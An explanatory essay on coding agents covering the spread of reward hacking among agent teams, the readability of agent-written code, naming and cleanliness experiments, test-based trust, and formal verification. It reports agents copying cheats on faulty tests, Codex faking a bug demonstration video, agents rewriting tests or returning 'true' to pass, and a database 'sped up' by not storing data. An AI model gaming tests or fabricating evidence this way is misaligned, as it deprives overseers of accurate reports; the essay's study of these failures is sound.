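Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code, so they can pick up one another's practices. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and the main analysis in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, much like the test for the coat, and instructions that forbade writing code for particular test inputs. It could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and explain the problem. Most of the agents ran GPT-5.6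 Luna.

Among agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that saw this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of agents that saw only honest work.

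An accepted cheat could influence an agent by implying permission or by showing it how to pass. The experiments suggest that both matter. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, although the code was the same. But even after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

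The habit of cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference narrowed to 39 against 32 per cent. In these experiments, cheating spread much more through examples of code than through written notes.

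In another experiment, Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256, let each see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the code was labelled "accepted". Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

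Warnings worked well if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after a warning from one honest agent, and 2 after two warnings. If the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

Models differ a great deal in how they respond to earlier cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites other research from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The problems were unusual because cheating was the only way to pass, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. A company can't use these results to predict how often its agents will cheat,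 but it does have reason to remove bad code from a shared repository quickly, because later agents may treat it as an example.

### Can people read what agents have learned?

So far, people can read most of what agents have learned outside the model, although Beck imagined a style of development that people might not understand. Kumar and colleagues save each change to a workflow as a code diff, which shows the lines added or removed, along with the supervising model's reasons. Lin and colleagues keep every version of the harness and a written prediction for each edit. The skills in Tan and colleagues' experiments are instructions in English. *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), points out that code suits agents because a computer can run it and check the results, and that the same code can be inspected.

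However, a file that people can open may still be hard to understand. A person can read a 12-item list of lessons in a minute, but would need much longer for a 1,364-line tool or a trip planner with hundreds of steps. It's also hard to tell from reading the parts how they will work together. The three useful parts of Lin and colleagues' harness added a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On the hardest tasks, the memory alone did better than the complete harness, apparently because several parts made the agent repeat the same checks.

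The habits that a model learns in training are harder to inspect, since they exist only as numbers. Developers learn about them by watching what the model does. Any programmer would recognise the habits that laboratories have reported, such as writing tests or fixing linter errors, but those are also the habits people are most likely to notice. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Its engineers run tests on each version, but they have no diff that shows which habits have changed.

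## Do coding agents need readable code?

Training can strengthen working habits that nobody prescribed, and it might also change the form of the code. People who expect readable code to disappear point to chess and Go. Programs that learned from human games had a human style, but after training against themselves they made moves that grandmasters struggled to explain. Today's coding models learned from code that people wrote, so they still choose sensible names and divide programs into logical parts. On this argument, models trained mainly for results will drop these habits and write code that works well but that no person can follow.

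On this view, little would be lost if coding agents stopped writing readable code. Programmers write comments and clear names for whoever has to change the code later, often after its author has left. An AI remains available, so its users can always ask it to explain or change the program.

The chess analogy is incomplete because a move has no further use once the game ends, while a program stays in use and whoever changes it next has to start from the existing code. This is true even if the same model makes the change, because a new session doesn't remember the old one unless the harness kept a record. The developer may also have replaced the model by then. So even if no person ever opens the file, agents still have to read the code. Whether they need what human readers need depends on how well agents can keep changing code that agents wrote, and on whether less readable code makes those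 changes harder.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing what happens when the author of a program has to change it later. It contains 36 problems with three to eight stages each, or 196 stages in total. One problem starts with a program that searches Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program at the first stage must rewrite much of it at the second. At every stage the agent receives the new requirements and the code it has already written, but not its earlier conversation.

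None of the 15 models passed every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8 per cent of stages. This is a strict measure, since one early mistake can cause every later stage to fail too. But agents also did worse on the core tests, which cover what the requirements state explicitly. They passed these at 64.6 per cent of stages at the start of a problem and 35.5 per cent at the end. The average cost of a stage more than doubled.

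The researchers also measured the code's verbosity and structural erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. To calculate it, the researchers give each function a mass, equal to the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. If the program's other five functions have four paths and 25 lines each, each has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, and erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

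Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The team compared the agents' programs with 473 Python projects from GitHub and tried telling agents to avoid wordy or over-engineered code.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion | Stages fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | 0.19 | 0.34 | – |
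| Agents, average | 0.44 | 0.68 | – |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 0.32 | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid such code | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

With that instruction, GPT-5.5 wrote code about as tidy as the average human project, at least by these two measures, but it passed fewer stages. So although agents' code got messier as their success fell, the experiment gives little reason to think that the mess caused the failures. The later stages may be harder, and the agent has more old features to keep working. The same is true of EvoClaw, where scores also fell sharply over a long series of changes.

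### The same repair on two versions of the code

Researchers can separate the quality of the code from the difficulty of the task by giving agents the same task and varying who wrote the code they start from. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. They emptied the functions relevant to a known bug or missing feature and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests that the original passed and still had the bug or lacked the feature. An agent then tried to fix the bug or add the feature, once in the human version and once in the agent's.

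Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered four models on four benchmarks. They did better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2 to 32.0 per cent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 46.3 to 38.6 per cent on the same benchmark, while GPT-5 hardly changed. In 454 cases an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. In 64 per cent of those it was the human-written version, which is too large a share to put down to chance.

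The usual measures of maintainability, such as the number of paths through the original functions and their length, didn't explain the difference. The best clue in the code was how it handled bad input and errors. Suppose the online shop's code has to look up the tax rate for an item:

```python
rate = item.tax_rate                      # version A
rate = getattr(item, "tax_rate", None)    # version B
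```

Both versions work if every item has a rate. If an item has none, version A stops with an error, while version B continues with an empty value. Both pass tests that include only complete items, but a later feature that reports incomplete items might rely on the error. When an agent's code differed from the human code in ways like this, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. A language model that examined the failures on agent code could trace only about a fifth of them to such differences, leaving most unexplained.

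The human version also had advantages unrelated to quality. The tests for the later task came from the original project, whose developers wrote them to fit their own code. The models may also have seen that code in training. The experiment shows that agents have more trouble when an agent has replaced part of a human project, which is a practical problem for companies with old systems. It doesn't show how agents would do in a project that agents had written from the start.

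People had no such trouble in an earlier experiment. In Borg, Hewett and colleagues' *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant. New developers then each received one of the results at random and extended it without AI. The two phases had 151 participants, nearly all professionals. Whether the starting code was written with AI made no significant difference to the second group's speed or the quality of its code. But the experiment took place in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions and a person still put the program together, so it is weak evidence about code that an agent wrote alone.

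### Would a maintainer accept it?

Another way to judge agents' code is to ask the people who maintain a project. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests for projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. Because maintainers disagree among themselves, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50 per cent.

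FrontierCode is a benchmark based on this kind of judgement. Lu, Pan and colleagues launched it for the coding company Cognition in June 2026 (*Introducing FrontierCode*). The agent has to fix an issue in an open-source project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each fix is checked against held-out tests and a list of criteria written by the project's maintainers. The criteria include clean style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour.

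Models score much lower on FrontierCode than on benchmarks that only run tests. The Decoder reported in June that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3 per cent on FrontierCode. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 and 13.4 per cent. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so style and conventions account for only part of the gap. Cognition's second version, announced in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) lists 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on that version, the best score in its comparison. Scores on different versions aren't strictly comparable, but model developers now have a measure of mergeable code on which they can try to improve their scores.

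However, maintainers judge code by human standards, and they may reject a change because they can't follow it, even if an agent could easily build on it. A low score on FrontierCode is a good reason not to merge agents' work unread into a project that people maintain. It is weaker evidence about projects that only agents will maintain, where what helps agents matters more.

### What happens when the names change

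Renaming every variable consistently doesn't change what a program does. Names should therefore matter only to readers, which makes them a good test of whether models read code as people do.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced meaningful names in code with labels such as "class1" and "var1". Given the original code for a game of Minesweeper, GPT-4o recognised the game and summarised its rules. After the names were replaced, it described updates to a grid line by line but did not identify their purpose. Its average score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. Summaries of short competition programs changed much less, probably because those programs already use names like "n" and "i".

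In a preliminary test, renaming also made it harder for a model to predict a program's output, even though names don't affect the output. First-attempt accuracy fell from 85.7 to 76.1 per cent on one set of programs and from 85.4 to 71.2 per cent on another. These models are now old, and they had to answer without running the code. An agent that can run the code has another way to find out what it does.

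Agents with a command line still do worse when the names in a codebase are changed. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks from SWE-bench Verified but translated the names of files, classes and functions into other plausible ones. "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite", while the original code still ran underneath.

| Model | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, new names | Increase in input tokens |
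|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 162% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 108% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 218% |

Changing the order of functions in a file, or rewriting the code near the bug in a different but equivalent form, had smaller effects. When all the changes were combined, most of the extra work went into finding the code to fix. In one task from the web framework Django, an agent working with the original names searched for a familiar term, found the faulty file almost at once, and needed 37 actions in all. With everything changed, the agent needed 217 actions to reach the same repair.

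Familiarity with the tasks probably explains much of this. Before seeing any of the code, each model could recall something specific about the solution to more than 65 per cent of the tasks, such as which file to change. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.3 per cent) with or without the changes, but used 22 per cent more input tokens with the changes. Because it solved so few tasks, a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

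Names therefore help models in two ways. A name's meaning shows what a piece of code is for, as it does for a person, and a familiar name can also help the model recall something from its training. That recall can become a handicap when the names change. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes agents that had to use a library under new names. Some fell back on the old names and others invented their own, and with heavy renaming their programs often failed to load.

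### Tidy code saves a little

Names are only one part of readability. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared clean and messy versions of six whole projects. Agents made three clean projects messier by duplicating code, adding unused code and merging small functions into large ones, and they cleaned up three messy projects. The two versions of each project behaved the same. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 attempts.

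The agent passed 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests on tidy code and 92.1 per cent on messy code, so tidiness made no real difference to success. On tidy code, it used about 7 per cent fewer input tokens and returned 34 per cent less often to files it had already edited. But these are averages, and the results varied widely. Across ten attempts at the same task, the highest input token count was typically 2.5 times the lowest, and on 11 of the 27 tasks designed to bring out a difference, the agent used more tokens on tidy code.

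The saving came from tasks that involved several parts of a program, where the agent used 10.7 per cent fewer input tokens. On tasks centred on one very complicated function, the agent saved nothing on average. Splitting such a function helps if the agent can then search for the piece it needs. In one project, the clean-up replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called about ten named helpers each, and the agent used 35 per cent fewer input tokens on one task. In another, the clean-up added helpers around the central code but left that code unchanged, and the agent had more to read.

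A 7 per cent saving may be too small to justify cleaning up code for the agent's sake. If the clean-up uses as many tokens as one ordinary change, it takes about 14 later changes to the same code to save that many. Much of a company's code will never be changed that often. But the experiment measured single changes, and the saving could be larger if the mess builds up over many of them.

Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose analyser supplied the definition of clean code. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) have a similar interest, because some of them work for CodeScene, which sells a measure called CodeHealth. For *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, they had language models restructure 5,000 Python files and found that files with better CodeHealth were more likely to behave the same afterwards. That is only an association, and the files came from programming competitions. Still,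 neither company found that readable code makes a dramatic difference to a machine, though both would have had reason to advertise such a result.

In *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, the training company Three Dots Labs argues for readable code on the grounds that good practices were always for the people who are responsible for the result. It says agents may work slightly better with clean code but are fast enough without it. Trivedi and Schmitt's numbers fit that claim about agents quite well.

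### Which languages suit agents?

If agents didn't share human needs, they might work better in a language that people find hard to read. Some programmers recommend very concise languages for agents because shorter programs take fewer tokens to write. In one comparison that Luu examined, solutions to small exercises took an average of 109 tokens in Clojure and 70 in J, a language that can express complex operations in a few symbols.

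Luu found no such advantage on larger tasks. He had GPT-5.6 Sol write a Zstd decompressor and a version of Pandoc, which converts documents between formats, in many programming languages. Programs in more popular languages tended to be more correct and cost less to generate, though the correlation was only weak to moderate. Obscure languages generally did worse. Assembly language, which is close to what the processor executes and laborious for people to use, also generally did worse, especially on the larger Pandoc task.

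Luu guesses that models do better in popular languages because they saw more of them in training, including code that AI companies generated to train them. The individual failures look like gaps in knowledge. At medium effort, 36 of 40 Clojure decompressors failed tests because they used the wrong function to convert bytes. At the highest effort, only five did. Two tasks are too few to show which language is best, as Luu warns.

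Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, also found that familiarity with a language saves agents work. They tested five models on problems of similar difficulty in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and the models were most efficient in Python. In less familiar languages, agents kept writing programs that didn't compile, and they revised solutions that already passed.

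A language designed for models can avoid this problem by staying close to one they know. In 2024 Zhensu Sun and colleagues introduced SimPy, a form of Python that drops much of the punctuation and layout that help people read code. GPT-4 used 10.4 per cent fewer tokens with SimPy than with Python on the same tasks. Each SimPy program has the same underlying structure as a Python program, so software can translate between the two. A model could therefore work in SimPy and get much of the possible token saving while people read ordinary Python.

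### Why models might share human needs, and when they might stop

Some of the needs agents share with people come from their training. A model trained on a lot of human code makes mistakes when a function called "calculate_tax" does something else. Different training could change this. If a model learned mostly from code that other models had written in their own style, that style would become the familiar one. Luu thinks an obscure language could make sense for someone with the budget to train a model on it.

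Models can already invent notations when asked. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes models that design compact symbolic languages for their own reasoning, to use fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Some of these languages stay close to English, and others look like rigid machine codes. A notation for reasoning through one problem is much simpler than a language for a program that thousands of agents will change, but these languages show that a model needn't be limited to the forms it learned from people.

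Agents and people also share needs that come from the work itself, which models would have even if they had never seen human code. An agent can take in only so much text at a time, and every token costs money, so it helps if the agent can find the right file without reading the others. This helps people too, because they can also take in only so much at a time. Modular design helps both by leaving fewer interactions to check after a change.

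So the prediction that code will stop following human style could be right about names, layout and idioms but wrong about structure. A program might consist of well-separated parts with labels that only a model understands. People would find it much harder to read than today's code, but a translator could restore the names, as SimPy's translator restores layout. People would lose more if agents stopped dividing programs into parts, but the experiments so far give no sign that this would help the agents.

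They also provide no evidence that training only to pass tests would produce code with well-separated parts. Developers who want to reward code that is easy to change could train agents on long problems like those in *SlopCodeBench*. The agents would then learn whatever structure makes their own work easier. People might find the resulting style strange, but the training would directly test whether agents need what people call readability.

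### Code that agents wrote for agents

OpenAI has tried building a product this way, though people chose most of the rules. According to CodeWisdom's *Awe and Harness* (2026), an article by a research team at Fudan University, three OpenAI engineers started with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, the team had grown to seven and had a beta product with over a million lines of code, all written by Codex. When something went wrong, the engineers worked out what the agent was missing and supplied it, rather than fixing the problem by hand.

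The team wanted above all to make the codebase legible to agents, and it arrived at a structure any experienced programmer would recognise. The code has six layers, from basic data types up to the user interface, and automatic checks enforce strict rules about which layers may depend on which. The team also wrote its principles into the repository, and agents regularly scan the code for violations and submit pull requests to fix them.

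Luu gives a reason for such precautions in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. When agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, he writes, anything left unconstrained will get worse quickly. *SlopCodeBench* found the same tendency on a small scale, where a prompt alone made the code tidier at first but mostly didn't stop the decline. Checks and regular clean-ups may work better because they act on every change.

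CodeWisdom takes the project as evidence that AI has made people more aware of the value of classical software engineering. The project does show that human ideas about structure can work in a million lines of code written by agents. But OpenAI's engineers already believed in layers and imposed them, and they had no second repository without layers for comparison. An agent free to choose its own structure might have found a better one or a worse one.

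AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, gave models more freedom. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the system develops the best ones further. This is closer to self-play than anything in ordinary software development, so it is a good place to look for code that doesn't resemble what people write. One result was a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Google chose it over an alternative based on deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers could understand it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

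AlphaEvolve's models were trained on human code, which probably kept the search close to code that people can follow. A much longer search, or one that starts from models trained on less human code, might produce programs that are harder to follow. In Google's case, though, the readable program also performed better, so Google didn't have to choose between performance and readability.

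## Can tests and proofs take the place of reading the code?

Almost nobody reads machine code. A programmer writes in a language such as C, a compiler translates the program into instructions for the processor, and the programmer trusts the result. Some developers now argue that agents will write source code from people's requests, and that people will read it as rarely as they read a compiler's output today.

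### How compilers earned their trust

A programming language has a defined meaning, so a compiler's output is either a faithful translation or a wrong one. The same compiler with the same settings also gives the same output every time, so when one user finds a bug, the developers can reproduce it and fix it for everyone. Developers have been fixing the major compilers this way for decades. For a few compilers there is also a proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, which showed in 2005 that researchers could formally verify a realistic, optimising C compiler. Trust in compilers still has limits, because they have many bugs and even CompCert had some, as Keles points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

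Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, expects every industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust that code. But he argues that nobody can certify a model the way people certified older code generators, because the same request can produce different code each time. In his view, people have to rely on the checks that surround the model instead.

Repeatability is probably the smaller part of the problem. A developer could make a model give the same answer every time, but a request in English would still leave most decisions open. Programmers who never look at machine code can still read the source, which determines what the program will do. If nobody reads the source either, the most precise description of the program anyone has read may be a few sentences in a prompt.

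However, a team can trust a program without trusting the agent that wrote it, because the team can check the program like any other. This is more work than trusting a compiler, because a proof about a compiler covers every program it translates, while a team has to check each program an agent writes and recheck it after every change.

Reading is an imperfect check too. Osmani cites a 2013 study at Microsoft that found only 14 per cent of 570 review comments were about defects. Most of the others shared knowledge, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's norms, which tests can't do. He also cites an Anthropic analysis that found an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Osmani notes that most of those bugs had got past people who were looking at the change. To replace reading as a way of finding bugs,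 tests and proofs only have to do better than such reviewers.

### A chip company that skipped review

Luu spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, which designed processors that ran the same software as Intel's. Its engineers asked for a code review only when they wanted a second opinion on something tricky. By Luu's account, Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

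The company relied on tests, almost none of them written by hand. When Luu left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were constantly generating and running tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 80 per cent of the machines ran new tests. The rest repeated old tests, mostly ones that had found a bug. One pass through the old tests took three months, so engineers ran a ten-minute selection before submitting a change. Luu estimates that testing took 55 per cent of the company's effort. He considers the usual practice of running the same tests on every change very inefficient, because a thousand different tests are more likely to find a bug than one test run a thousand times.

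People often tell Luu that this works only for processors, where a detailed specification defines what each instruction must do. He answers that he has since tried the method on every kind of software that somebody said it wouldn't suit, and that it worked each time. He gives no figures for those projects. Centaur also differed from a company full of agents in that people designed its processors and understood their own work. Its record is good evidence that tests can replace a second reader, but little evidence about code that no person wrote.

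Agents also don't test the way Centaur's engineers did, as the weak tests in Luu's Zstd experiment showed. The compiler engineer Em Chu told him that agents seem to aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu hasn't managed to build a loop of agents that keeps improving software without outside feedback. That feedback can come from a person, or from releasing a change to a small share of users and watching what happens. Complaints are a weak signal, though. When Luu compared major incidents at his company with its support tickets, he typically found about one ticket for every 200 affected users.

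It also matters who produces the evidence. In 2025 Luu asked Codex which change had introduced a bug, then asked for a video as proof. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu repeated the steps by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. If nobody reads the code, the tests have to run in a system the agent can't alter.

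### StrongDM's software factory

In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes a team that he and two colleagues founded in July 2025 at StrongDM, a security software company where he is chief technology officer. The team develops software under two rules: people must not write code, and people must not review it. McCarthy suggests that a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day on tokens for each human engineer.

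The team didn't get far until it added tests, but the agents then began to take shortcuts. A function that always returns "true", for instance, will pass a narrow test. An agent can also rewrite a test that is stored with the code. The team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase, like held-out tests.

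A language model judges the results, partly because much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents and doesn't behave the same way each time. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user.

StrongDM's software depends on other companies' services, including the login service Okta and the messaging service Slack. The team built clones of six of these services, copying their interfaces and their unusual behaviour. The clones let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. McCarthy writes that building such a clone was always possible but never made economic sense before.

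Willison saw a demonstration before StrongDM described the method publicly. He and Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) link the method to Dan Shapiro's term "dark factory", which comes from plants where robots work without lights. The article objects that a team building security infrastructure now treats human review as an obstacle, and that existing regulation isn't ready for the change in who is responsible for how software behaves.

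McCarthy's account explains the method well, but it includes no defect rates, so it can't show that the method works as well as review. The product, the clone and the judge could also share a mistake. For example, if agents misunderstand when Okta ends a user's session, they could build that mistake into both the product and the clone, and the judge might not notice. The team could catch this by regularly running some scenarios on the real service.

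### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Suppose an agent has rewritten the online shop's checkout, and the new version fails on a share p of orders. If a team tests it on n orders drawn independently at random, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 per cent and n is 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So if all 3,000 orders succeed, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, if all n orders succeed, the limit is about 3/n.

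A shop with 100,000 orders a day could still have up to 100 failures a day at that rate. To lower the limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the team would need about 3 million runs without a failure. It can do that only if each run takes little time and computing power and a program can check whether it succeeded.

The calculation also assumes that the test orders resemble the real ones. If one order in 10,000 combines a gift card with a partial refund, 3,000 random orders have only a 26 per cent chance of including one. If the team's test generator never produces orders with gift cards, the chance is zero however long it runs. If an agent repairs its code until a fixed set of 3,000 orders passes, the result shows only that those orders work, so the test needs new orders. The limit also applies to only one version of the program, so strictly the count starts again after each change.

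Tests can also miss a requirement so obvious that nobody thought to check it. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that still passed the tests.

### Proving it for every input

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem, because a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions. Lorica's example is lean-zip, a compression program written in the proof language Lean. The program's central requirement is that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original. A person can read that requirement, and Lean can check the proof, so nobody has to read the proof.

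Even this specification is incomplete. A program that left all data unchanged would meet it but save no space. The specification also has to require output in the standard format, and somebody has to measure how small the files become.

Until recently, proofs about real software took experts years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Keles puts the proof's length at a billion lines. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

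Both projects worked on the machine instructions instead of the source code. As Keles explains, this means nobody has to trust the compiler or describe the meaning of each programming language mathematically. It also means the guarantee doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the source.

The guarantees are narrower than the phrase "formally verified" suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's proofs show that programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 points where outside data enters the libraries, and they rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. A program with such a proof could still charge the wrong tax every time. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal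 Harness* (2026), the Signal proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library. Keles would like people to name the properties that have been verified instead of talking about "formally verified software".

### Proofs of the wrong thing

A specification can look right and require almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, another language with a built-in proof checker, it might look like this:

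```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The "ensures" line states that the result meets the condition called MaxCorrect, and Dafny can prove that it does. But the condition only requires a number that isn't negative, so the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. The condition should require the result to be at least as large as every number in the list and to be in the list itself. Without the second requirement, 100 would qualify.

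Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming problems with a method from earlier research. On one benchmark, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 per cent contained no "ensures" line, and only 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a separate specification. The verifier's acceptance can therefore mean very little, as with the abstract proofs that agents wrote in Luu's Zstd experiment. These figures don't measure how well the model can write specifications, because the example in the prompt had no "ensures" line.

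The team then used its own system, which rejects any program whose promise doesn't refer to the specification. Between 11 and 15 per cent of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. The most likely reason is that the specification didn't capture what the problem required. Tests are still useful after a proof because they can reveal that somebody has proved the wrong thing.

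Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells help with this, but the Dafny results support their argument. They also describe a benefit that doesn't need a perfect specification. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe part of his team's software in Lean, and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs.

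### Seventeen million unread lines

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof that nobody had read. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. Their checks answered four questions:

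1. Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of the checkers come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

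Only the first question required people to judge what something means, and the statement is short. The zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another. If the function is zero at s, and s is not one of the exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The definition of the zeta function takes more work, but Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published both in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

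Alpöge also proved a more general hypothesis, and its formal statements came with the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through all twenty-odd lines of these statements, removing one clause at a time to see what changes. Two of the statements use "less than" to exclude zeros that don't belong, and "less than or equal to" would make each a different claim. People can check twenty lines this closely, but they couldn't check 17 million this way.

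The checks show that the hypothesis is true without explaining why. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has been writing a readable account with the help of AI. His 265-page draft of 22 November still relies on 13 intermediate claims that it doesn't prove.

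On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a version of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The theorem statements were unchanged, and Rubinstein's checks of the compact edition finished without errors a day later. The group had removed more than 99 per cent of the proof, and nobody needed to compare the versions line by line. A software team could replace unreadable code just as safely if it had an equally complete specification.

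### A shop is harder to specify than the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis hasn't changed since 1859, and mathematicians agree on what it means. A business application has many more requirements, and people disagree about some of them. For example, the shop's 10 per cent tax on a 96p item is 9.6p. If a customer buys three and the program rounds the tax on each item to the nearest penny, the customer pays 30p in tax. If it adds up the basket first, the tax is 28.8p, which rounds to 29p. An agent could prove that either version follows its formula, but somebody who knows the tax rules has to say which formula the shop should use. The same goes for gift cards, partial refunds and deliveries abroad.

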